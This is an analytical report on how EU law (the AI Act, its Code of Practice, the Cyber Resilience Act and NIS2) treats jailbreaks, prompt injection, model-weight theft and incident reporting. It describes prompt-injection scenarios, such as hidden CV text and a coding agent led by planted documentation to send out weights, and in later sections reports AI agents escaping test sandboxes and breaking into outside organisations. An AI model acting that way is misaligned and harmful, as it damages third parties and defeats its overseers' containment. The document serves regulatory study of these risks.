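The Code doesn't define "sufficiently robust". It sets no maximum success rate for jailbreaks and no minimum number of hours that a model must withstand attacks by an expert. The rule on testers' skill comes closest to specifying an attacker, but it depends on risk scenarios that each developer writes. One developer might assume a lone amateur with a free weekend and another a trained biologist working with an experienced jailbreaker, and both could report that their models passed.

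This makes Commitment 5 harder to enforce. An inspector can check fairly quickly whether a company uses multi-factor authentication. To show that a model is not resistant enough to jailbreaks, the AI Office has to argue about how dangerous the model is, who would misuse it and how much risk is acceptable. But a checklist against jailbreaks might soon be out of date, and a developer could complete it without making the model harder to jailbreak.

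The commitments also differ in wording, requiring "appropriate" safety mitigations but an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues examined the same two words in the Act's Articles 15 and 55. In English, "adequate" could suggest a lower standard, but the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions of the Act each use a single word for both. The different wording in the Code therefore probably does not mean that its drafters wanted weaker protection against theft than against jailbreaks.

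### Prompt injection and the limits of a model-level duty

The word "jailbreaking" appears twice in the chapter, in Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3, but "prompt injection" doesn't appear. The nearest provision is in Measure 7.1, which requires developers to tell the AI Office how the model is intended to prioritise different kinds of instructions. A developer might write that the vendor's instructions take priority over anything in an uploaded document. Hidden text in a CV works by upsetting this order, but Measure 7.1 only requires developers to describe the order they intend.

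"Adversarial pressure" is broad enough to include prompt injection, because the Code gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning only as examples. But Measure 5.1 is about whether safety mitigations hold, and hidden white text that asks for first place in a ranking may not break any of them. If the hidden text contains a jailbreak, such as a trick that makes a coding agent write malware, Measure 5.1 applies just as it would if a user had typed it.

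The Code also regulates models rather than the products around them. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, a developer's duties apply whether it supplies the model alone or embedded in a system or product. But embedding the model in an email assistant doesn't make the model's developer responsible for the assistant's whole design. The Code asks developers to consider the software they can reasonably foresee others building the model into. If a developer sells its own assistant, it must monitor the model as part of that product.

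The developer's duties under the Code extend only to systemic risks. Suppose an attacker sends a company an email with hidden instructions, and the company's email assistant forwards its client list to the attacker. This could ruin the company, but a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Developers must always assess four such risks:

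- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- large-scale manipulation of people

The theft of one company's client list fits none of them.

The answer might change if 5,000 companies used assistants built on the same model, and each hijacked assistant forwarded the email to its contacts. The Code mentions privacy and economic security among the wider risks for developers to consider, and it treats access to tools and the number of users as possible sources of systemic risk. Small models also follow hidden instructions, so a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models. That argument is weaker for agents, because companies are more likely to give a capable model access to their mailboxes.

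In most cases, the Code leaves prompt injection to the company that builds the product. Article 15 of the AI Act covers the standard example, hidden text in a CV, but only because recruitment software counts as high-risk. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The Office could propose an addition then.

### Where safety and security come back together

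Each developer's Safety and Security Framework has to cover mitigations against both jailbreaks and model theft. METR interprets the Code as requiring the Framework to explain how the developer will comply with Commitments 2 to 6. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares eight AI companies' policies with the Code, puts Measure 5.1 and Commitment 6 under one heading, "Mitigation Measures". Developers that sign the Safety and Security chapter also accept both commitments. The European Commission lists xAI as having signed only this chapter of the Code, so xAI has accepted the duties on both jailbreaks and theft.

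The decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable also covers both. Developers must leave a safety margin that allows for people circumventing or disabling the mitigations. If the overall risk is too high, they must improve safety, security or both before they proceed. A simplified calculation shows why it makes sense to consider the two together:

yearly risk of serious misuse ≈ risk through jailbreaks + risk through stolen weights

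Suppose a developer estimates the risk from jailbreaks at 0.1% and the risk from stolen weights at 1%, for a total of 1.1%. Halving the number of successful jailbreaks would lower the total only to 1.05%, but halving the risk of theft would lower it to 0.6%. A team responsible only for jailbreaks might not notice that the company should spend any additional money on server security.

The results go into a single Model Report, which has entries on both security and safety. The safety entry must describe every safety mitigation, how it satisfies Measure 5.1, and its limitations. It must also compare the risks with all mitigations in place to the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. The AI Office can use this comparison to see how much the model's safety depends on the mitigations working.

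Commitment 9 sets up one reporting channel for serious incidents. The reporting deadline depends on the damage, regardless of whether a safety or a security failure caused it. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Result | Initial report within | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | A jailbroken model helps an attacker to destroy power-grid equipment |
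| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days | An intruder copies the weights, or a jailbroken model breaks into a hospital's database |
| Death of a person | 10 days | A poisoner uses a recipe obtained through a jailbreak |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | A jailbroken model helps somebody to sabotage a factory |

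The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by the model or an unauthorised actor. A developer may therefore have to report an intruder who reached the weights but failed to copy them. The Code sets no specific reporting deadline for a jailbreak that causes no harm, but the jailbreak might still count as a near miss, which can require the developer to update its Model Report.

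Until an incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must analyse the root cause, including the inputs used and any mitigations that failed or were circumvented. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

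Vendors of high-risk systems report incidents under a different provision, Article 73, and draft guidance by the European Commission (2025) treats the two regimes separately. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a law firm's summary of that guidance, lists deaths, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights among the reportable incidents, but not cybersecurity breaches as such. If somebody steals the weights of a CV screener, the vendor may have nothing to report under Article 73 until the theft leads to one of these harms.

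### Measures on both sides of the line

Several of the Code's measures could belong to either commitment. Checks on training data, for example, appear in three places. Developers may look for signs of poisoning when they gather information about risks, they may filter the data as a safety mitigation, and they must check it for tampering as a defence against insiders. One inspection could serve all three purposes if the staff who screen the data for dangerous chemistry can also recognise signs of sabotage.

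The Code lists sandboxes as a security measure because they stop a model from copying its own weights, but a model that tries to escape is also behaving unsafely. Limits on interface output protect the weights from both human thieves and the model itself. The Code lists withholding a new model's weights at first as an example of a *safety* mitigation, even though this keeps outsiders from getting them.

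Testing for jailbreaks can create a security risk because evaluators may receive a version of the model without its usual refusals, which would be especially attractive to thieves. The Code therefore requires developers to account for the risks of this access and secure the evaluations. Outside evaluators must also have suitable information security.

### Arguments for and against the division

The chapter doesn't explain why it separates jailbreaks from theft. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists four working groups, one of which handled technical risk mitigation as a whole, so the separation didn't come from different groups of experts drafting the two parts.

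A practical reason is that the work requires different people. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, described the chapter to its readers as a matter of cyber and physical security, insider risks and enterprise security risk management. These are established jobs, but few people who do them know how to train a model to refuse a request. The evidence is also different, since a security team can show access logs and encryption settings, while a safety team has to show how the model behaved in thousands of conversations. Server security is also the more mature field, so it is easier to write a checklist for.

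The UK government drew a similar boundary, though it wasn't discussing the EU's Code. Its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* concentrated on cyber risks to AI and left aside "wider issues such as safety". Its *Government response on cyber security for AI* then set out a separate voluntary code on the subject. But the call for views also described cyber security as a "key underpinning of AI safety", so the boundary mainly served to limit the project's scope.

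The main legal argument against the division is Nolte and colleagues' reading of Article 55(1)(d). Booth and Woolslayer, in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, make a more practical case for treating the subjects together, describing adversarial testing, channels for reporting vulnerabilities and payments for finding them as parts of one security approach. They work for HackerOne, which sells these services, so they have a commercial interest in a broad definition of security. Still, an outsider who finds a flaw may not know which team is responsible for it, and with a single reporting channel they wouldn't need to.

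AI agents are the strongest reason to doubt the division. Suppose a developer uses its own model as a coding agent and gives it access to the servers that hold the weights. An attacker hides instructions in the documentation of a free software package, and the agent reads them and starts sending the weights to an outside address. The safety team may have tested only whether the model would explain how to make weapons, and the security team may have assumed that the agent would follow the developer's instructions. The developer would then lose the weights even if each team had done its own job properly.

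Commitment 6 covers prompt injection that uses a document to make an AI agent help steal model weights, because every Security Goal must account for insiders, including AI models. The developer therefore has to limit what the agent can access and run it in a sandbox. It would also be sensible for the safety and security teams to try this attack on the agent together.

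## How do the Cyber Resilience Act and other EU security laws fit in?

prEN 18282 leaves out passwords, server security and software updates, but two other EU laws cover them in detail. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products, and the NIS2 Directive sets them for organisations in important sectors. Neither law is specifically about AI, so a company that sells AI comes under them only if its product or business fits their general definitions.

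### Security requirements for products

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks, check any components it takes from other companies or free software projects, and sell the product with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must then supply free security updates for as long as customers are likely to use the product, normally at least five years.

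A vendor that follows prEN 18282 but ships its product with an easily guessed password would probably break the Cyber Resilience Act. Most of that law's requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 of the AI Act begins to apply to recruitment software. Its duty to report attacks has applied since 11 September 2026.

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, which have their own rules. An AI tool that reads X-rays is a medical device, so its maker can't use the Cyber Resilience Act to show compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act.

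### One set of evidence for two laws

If employers install the CV screener on their own computers, it is both a product with digital elements and a high-risk AI system. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets the vendor satisfy the cybersecurity requirements of both laws together. The screener counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 on three conditions:

- the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements for secure design
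- the vendor's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet the same Act's requirements
- the vendor's EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the product's compliance, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires

Because of the last condition, Article 12 mainly saves paperwork. A vendor can include the cybersecurity risk assessment in the one the AI Act requires, but it still has to do the AI-specific work, for which it could use prEN 18282. A vendor with strong passwords and prompt updates that has never considered hidden text in CVs can't demonstrate the protection Article 15 requires. Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act says that the risk assessment should cover attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's behaviour, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights.

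The declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection, which is odd because a declaration is usually a short formal statement and the evidence is in the technical documentation. An authority that doubted the screener's security would presumably ask for both the declaration and the documentation.

The vendor follows the AI Act's conformity assessment procedure, which for recruitment software normally means that the vendor checks its own product. Where the AI Act requires an outside body to do the assessment, that body can also check the cybersecurity requirements if the authorities have confirmed that it is competent to do so.

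Manufacturers of a product that the Cyber Resilience Act lists as important or critical may have to follow that Act's stricter assessment procedure for the cybersecurity requirements, even if the AI Act would let them assess the product themselves. One example might be a baby monitor marketed as able to recognise a child's emotions, because baby monitors are on the list and the AI Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk. Without this exception, a manufacturer could reduce outside scrutiny of a product by adding an AI feature to it.

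Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover accuracy or robustness. If the screener rejects every applicant who uses a new CV layout, the vendor may breach Article 15 of the AI Act even though its cybersecurity is excellent. The AI Act's other requirements, such as human oversight, also still apply.

The Omnibus repeated the rule, unchanged, in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act. In recital 19, the European Parliament and Council explain that they wanted to make the connection between the two laws more visible. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the new paragraph starts to apply, but the paragraph has little practical effect until Article 15 applies.

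The Omnibus affected the link more by changing the dates. Under the original timetable, Article 15 of the AI Act would have applied to recruitment software 16 months before the Cyber Resilience Act, and vendors could not have relied on Article 12 of the latter in the meantime. The gap is now nine days. For AI in regulated products, the Cyber Resilience Act will apply nearly eight months before Article 15.

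### Is a model behind an online interface a product?

A general-purpose model that customers can use only through an online interface is probably not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act covers hardware and software products and their "remote data processing", meaning processing on distant servers that a product needs to work and that the manufacturer is responsible for. Online services that don't support such a product fall outside the Act. According to Recital 12, NIS2 covers cloud services, including software that customers use over the internet.

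If the developer also sells a phone app that sends questions to the model, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the app as a product. It also covers the servers that answer the app's questions, because the app doesn't work without the model. Recital 11 gives a similar example of a mobile app that needs an interface or database provided by the manufacturer. Companies that call the same model from their own software don't become responsible for the developer's servers in this way, because the developer designed and runs them.

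Even for the app, the Act's rules on remote processing do not require the developer to protect all of its systems, according to Recital 11. A server that stores a backup of the weights but handles no customer requests would probably be outside the Act, although a thief could steal the model from it too.

It is less clear whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers downloadable models. The Act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", whereas weights are numbers. A developer that sells weights together with a program to run them is selling software, but a file of weights on its own is harder to classify. The Act generally does not treat giving away an open-source model as putting a product on the market if the developer earns no money from it.

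The original CV screener is a web page where recruiters upload applications, so it probably isn't a product under the Act either. If it isn't, its vendor can't use Article 12. But if the vendor gives employers a small program that connects the page to their personnel database, that program would be a product, and the Act might also cover the vendor's servers.

### NIS2 and the security of organisations

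NIS2 is an EU directive, so each member state has to write it into national law. It requires organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health, banking and digital infrastructure, to protect their networks and information systems. They must manage risks from suppliers, control access, use encryption where appropriate and prepare for incidents. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 also covers office networks and backup servers.

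NIS2 covers cloud providers and data centres, among other organisations. It has no separate category for AI developers, but a company that sells access to its model over the internet may count as a cloud provider. NIS2 describes cloud services in terms of computing resources, and one could object that the company's customers are buying answers instead. However, Recital 12 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act suggests a broad view of cloud services, since it includes software as a service among them.

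NIS2 generally applies only to cloud providers that are at least medium-sized, which usually means 50 or more employees or a turnover above EUR 10 million.

| What the company offers | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| CV screener for installation, from a firm of 15 | Yes | Generally no |
| CV screener in a web browser, from a firm of 15 | Probably no | Generally no |
| CV screener in a web browser, from a firm of 100 | Probably no | Probably yes |
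| Large model available only through an online interface | Probably no | Probably yes |
| Phone app that depends on the developer's own large model | Yes, including the servers it needs | Probably yes |

Article 15 is especially important for the small firm with a web-based screener, because neither of the other laws is likely to require the firm to secure its servers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does, however, require it to protect applicants' personal data.

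An employer may come under NIS2 even if its vendor does not, and it may then press the vendor to improve its security. A hospital that buys the screener, for example, has to consider the risks from its suppliers, so it might refuse to connect the product to its personnel database until the vendor adds multi-factor authentication.

### Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act

A vendor can also rely on the presumption in Article 42(2) of the AI Act for systems certified under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. A certificate or a statement of conformity under one of that Act's schemes is enough, provided the scheme's reference has been published in the Official Journal.

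Certification doesn't yet help the vendor of a CV screener much. The first scheme, EUCC, has been open to applicants since February 2025. It uses the Common Criteria, an international method for testing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A laboratory checks whether a product does what its manufacturer claims. A certificate that a screener encrypts its files would therefore not cover how it reacts to hidden instructions, unless the manufacturer had also made a claim about this and the laboratory had found a way to test it.

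A scheme for cloud services might suit online products better, but it has been slow to appear. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a draft in December 2020, and governments then disagreed about whether to exclude providers subject to foreign laws from the highest level of certification.

In January 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act. The proposal, often called the Cybersecurity Act 2, would normally give ENISA 12 months to prepare a certification scheme. This could make certificates for AI products more realistic, but somebody would still have to work out what to test. The proposal's rules on risky suppliers of digital technology could also affect AI companies if the law treats their products as part of a critical supply chain.

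### Reporting the same attack several times

The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 have almost the same reporting deadlines, though they apply to different events.

| | Cyber Resilience Act: exploited vulnerability | Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident | NIS2: significant incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
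| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notification | One month after the fuller notification |

The first two deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the problem. Both laws require much faster reporting than the Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

The reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act also applies to products already on the market. The vendor of an installed CV screener therefore has a cybersecurity duty under EU law now, a year before Article 15 of the AI Act applies to it. The vendor must report a vulnerability if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission, but doesn't have to report one that a researcher found in good faith. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

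These rules fit ordinary software bugs better than weaknesses of language models. Suppose the vendor discovers that an applicant used hidden text to rank first. The model's inability to tell instructions from content seems to meet the Act's definition of a vulnerability, which includes any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available, but nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. The vendor could report a filter that removes hidden text, but if another applicant then got past the filter, it is unclear whether that would be a new vulnerability or the old one.

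A single break-in can also require several reports. Suppose an intruder gets into the servers of a vendor with 100 employees, adds malicious code to the screener's next update and copies old job applications. The vendor would have to report the break-in as a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act and probably as a significant incident under NIS2. It would normally also have to tell the data protection authority about the copied applications within 72 hours under the GDPR.

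The Cyber Resilience Act provides for a single reporting platform, run by ENISA, for reports under that Act only. A manufacturer files each report once, and the platform makes it available to the national response team and ENISA. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a broader entry point for reports under NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws. The proposal is part of the Digital Package, which covers data, cybersecurity and AI, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The AI part of the package became law in July 2026, but it does not create the entry point. For now, companies have to report separately under each law.

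### The dispute over gaps and overlaps

Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, is unusually good at finding security holes in software, and in 2026 it started a debate about whether the EU's laws are sufficient. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, members of the European Parliament questioned the Commission about it in a committee on 6 May. Despina Spanou, a deputy director-general at the Commission, replied that the existing framework was "designed to be future-proof" and that the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act together would ensure a high level of cybersecurity for AI systems with systemic risks and AI-enabled products.

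This is too optimistic for AI products in general. A chatbot that a 15-person firm supplies to an online shop may come under neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor Article 15, and Article 55 does not protect the chatbot's connection to the shop's customer records. Many requirements also don't apply until December 2027, which is why Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, wanted the Cyber Resilience Act to apply sooner. Spanou herself accepted that talks on the Cybersecurity Act 2 might reveal gaps, including some related to AI.

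But the members were mostly worried about whether the EU could defend hospitals and banks against attackers who use AI, whereas Article 15 and the Cyber Resilience Act aim to make products harder to attack. Secure products are a good defence against any attacker, but Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, pointed out that most of the risk comes from old software. Apart from its reporting duty, the Cyber Resilience Act generally does not apply to products sold before December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. It will therefore do little about a hospital's old patient database. NIS2 is more relevant because it requires the hospital to manage the risk however old its software is.

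Leila Chaibi, a French member of The Left, doubted that the rules could deal with open models of similar ability, which she thought might appear within six to twelve months. The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks before they publish such a model, but it is unlikely to deter criminals who download one from abroad.

The Commission responded with the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July. It contains nine key actions, among them:

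- a European centre for evaluating AI models, planned for 2027
- guidance on how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities
- a secure platform for testing how well AI finds and fixes vulnerabilities
- a campaign to repair widely used open-source software
- a competition to develop AI that helps security teams fix vulnerabilities

The plan creates no new security duties for AI developers or vendors. It urges member states to finish putting NIS2 into national law, which they were supposed to do by October 2024. It also says that companies must assess and reduce the risks of data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection under the "relevant provisions" of the AI Act. This supports the view that Article 15 covers prompt injection without naming it. But the plan doesn't specify which provisions, and a court could interpret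 them differently.

The European Commission again called the legal framework fit for the task in its press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) was more critical in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, describing the plan as mostly recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access to American models. He also reported that technology companies dispute whether the AI Act's rules apply before a model goes on the market. If they don't, the Commission might have no power to demand security for a model that a developer has trained but not yet released. The Code of Practice covers that period, but only for its signatories.

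Companies have complained more about having to do the same work twice than about gaps in the rules. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that complying with the AI Act was more burdensome than expected. They wanted to avoid unnecessary duplication of tests, documents and reports, and moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements partly because of possible overlaps. The Commission must also request standards that let manufacturers comply with the AI Act and certain product-safety laws in Annex I together, but the Cyber Resilience Act is not one of those laws.

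The complaint is more convincing for reporting than for the security requirements. Article 12 already lets a vendor use the same evidence for both laws, and most of the measures are different. Encrypting a server and removing hidden text from a CV, for example, protect against different attacks. But describing one break-in to three authorities takes time from the people trying to repair the damage.

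## Who enforces these duties, and what have they asked so far?

Under the AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. For the CV screener, a national authority will check whether the vendor complies with Article 15, and the AI Office checks whether the developer of the underlying model complies with Article 55. So far only the AI Office has cybersecurity duties to enforce, because Article 15 doesn't apply yet.

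### When the AI Office supervises the product too

Article 75 makes an exception for companies that build both the model and the product. If the developer of a language model sells its own CV screener, the AI Office supervises both. According to Mondaq, the exception covers products built by another company in the same group. It also covers AI systems built into the very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office would therefore supervise a system that ranks applicants for employers on a designated professional networking site.

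The 2024 version of Article 75 already let the AI Office supervise products built by the model's own provider. The Omnibus made that competence exclusive, so such a company has one supervisor. The Commission proposed the change to centralise oversight of a large number of AI systems. This helps with attacks that involve both model and product. If hidden text in a CV misleads the model developer's own CV-screening tool, the AI Office can ask why the model followed the text and why the upload page let it through. When the vendor and the model developer are separate companies, one authority supervises the product and another supervises the model.

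Under Article 89, a separate vendor that builds on a general-purpose model still has the right to complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the Act. A complaint can give the AI Office a reason to start asking questions, but it doesn't prove a breach.

A new Article 75a lets the AI Office interview people and inspect company premises for products under its exclusive competence. Articles 91 and 92, which contain its main powers over models, don't provide for such visits. This is odd, because Article 55 covers the security of a model's physical infrastructure, which is easiest to check on site.

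### From a request to a fine

The AI Office normally starts with a request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Accounts differ on what happens if a developer doesn't answer a request. According to Mondaq, this can lead directly to a fine. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the Commission can fine the company only if a second request also fails. Article 101 allows fines for not complying with a request and doesn't mention a second one, so Euractiv is probably describing how the Commission intends to proceed.

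If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts the European Commission recruited to advise on the Act. The AI Office can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means. Testers could use this access to find out how easy the model is to jailbreak, but they would learn little about who can access the stored weights. The AI Office will therefore depend mostly on documents to assess protections against weight theft.

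The AI Office also needs qualified staff to carry out evaluations. In June 2026, it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with a technical background, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In October, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an article by the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express, put the total at around 125. The two figures may cover different groups of staff. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office has far too few people. The EU also had to wait months for access to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls.

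The next power is to require measures. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, after an evaluation has raised serious concerns, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Finally, it can impose a fine under Article 101 if the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently:

maximum fine = the higher of EUR 15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

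The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of EUR 20 billion is EUR 600 million, because 3% of its turnover is more than the fixed amount of EUR 15 million. The fixed amount sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million. The actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and can be much lower.

Article 99 sets the same general ceiling for a breach of Article 15, but for small and medium-sized companies the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts. If the vendor of the CV screener has a turnover of EUR 10 million, it can't be fined more than EUR 300,000.

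| | Article 55, models | Article 15, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the fine | The Commission | Usually a national authority |
| Ceiling for large companies | EUR 15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | The same |
| Ceiling for misleading answers to the authority | EUR 15 million or 3% | EUR 7.5 million or 1% |

### Who has signed the Code

The AI Office's first checks depend on whether a developer has signed the Code of Practice. The European Commission has said that it will concentrate on whether signatories adhere to the Code.

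The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 less prominent companies. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Some listed companies may not have accepted this chapter, because the Commission makes it optional for developers that have no systemic-risk model and don't plan to build one.

Meta announced before the first signatures that it would not sign the Code, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

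Article 55 still binds these companies if they provide systemic-risk models in the EU. They have to demonstrate compliance "through other means", which the Commission does not specify. To show that it meets the cybersecurity duty, such a developer would presumably have to explain which attackers it expects, what it does to stop them and how it knows that this works. It might well produce something like a Security Goal and a list of measures. But Meta, unlike a signatory, would first have to persuade the AI Office that its method is good enough.

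### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Its first requests date from 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. He gives the document's title as "Simple request for information". Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong for the first requests, since Euractiv and the news service MLex both reported them on 26 August.

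Reports of how many companies received them also conflict. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests on safety, security and training data. Euractiv and Mondaq applied the figure of 30 to the requests on copyright and training data alone. In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on security and about 20 had received questions on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. "More than 30" is therefore most likely the approximate total for both groups.

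The copyright requests have nothing to do with cybersecurity. They went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data, which Article 53 requires, or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. The security requests covered three subjects:

- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations
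- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Virkkunen described the first subject, security, to Euractiv mainly as a matter of theft. When she addressed the scientific panel on 9 October, she added that the security questions also concerned whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). On the second subject, the Commission also enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work, including the need for enough time and expertise.

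In August, Virkkunen would not say which companies had received the requests. In October, she told European news agencies that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (dpa, 2026). Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* also named Google. At least some of the companies replied, and in November the AI Office was still analysing the answers.

### Agents that left their test environments

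By then, the Commission also had more specific questions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. The Portuguese news site ECO reports that more than 700 agents took part (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case involving three companies, which Google reported in September.

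Unlike the attacks on the CV screener, these cases began with tests that the developers had set up themselves. The victims were other organisations.

The AI Office found out about some incidents late. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI did report another case, in which its agents had written about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki over two months. The Commission would not say when it received that report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Code sets deadlines for two categories, security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of posts by AI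 agents doesn't fit neatly into either.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture, partly because developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

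Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's questions about the incidents to October. The Commission may have contacted the companies more than once, but only the November date comes from Virkkunen herself. In early December, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, to begin that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. In October, Constantin's article had cited Euronews as saying the Commission was "investigating" the two companies, but this also referred to requests for information. The Commission has not announced a fine or a formal proceeding against either company.

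### Which duty the incidents engage

The duty to protect the model, if it means only keeping the weights safe, is the least convincing basis for a case. The published accounts describe intrusions into other organisations' systems and don't mention stolen weights. An agent can attack a distant server while the model that controls it keeps running on the developer's computers.

A case based on containment is stronger, because the Code treats AI models as possible insiders and requires a sandbox for them. If an agent can reach the internet from a sandbox that was supposed to be closed, the weights might leave by the same route. But a limit on outgoing data could block a file as large as the weights and still let through the short commands an agent needs for an attack. An escape is therefore a good reason to examine the developer's compliance with Commitment 6, but it doesn't prove a breach.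 Virkkunen's question about environments that models cannot break out of suggests that the Commission sees containment as part of security.

The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, in Article 55(1)(b), fits these incidents best. The Code requires developers to assess four risks, including loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks, and these incidents involved some of both. ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026) reports that Virkkunen cited this duty in a speech in Dublin when she discussed agents that had escaped. Bloomberg's sources also mentioned a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research.

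The Commission would have to show that the developer should have foreseen that its agents might get out and did too little to prevent it. The duty concerns possible risks, so the Commission wouldn't have to show that the incident itself did large-scale damage, even if OpenAI or Anthropic objected that a break-in at a few organisations is too small to be a systemic risk. The risk must also exist at EU level, which is one reason for the Commission to ask whether the incidents affected European organisations.

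### Does the Act apply to tests?

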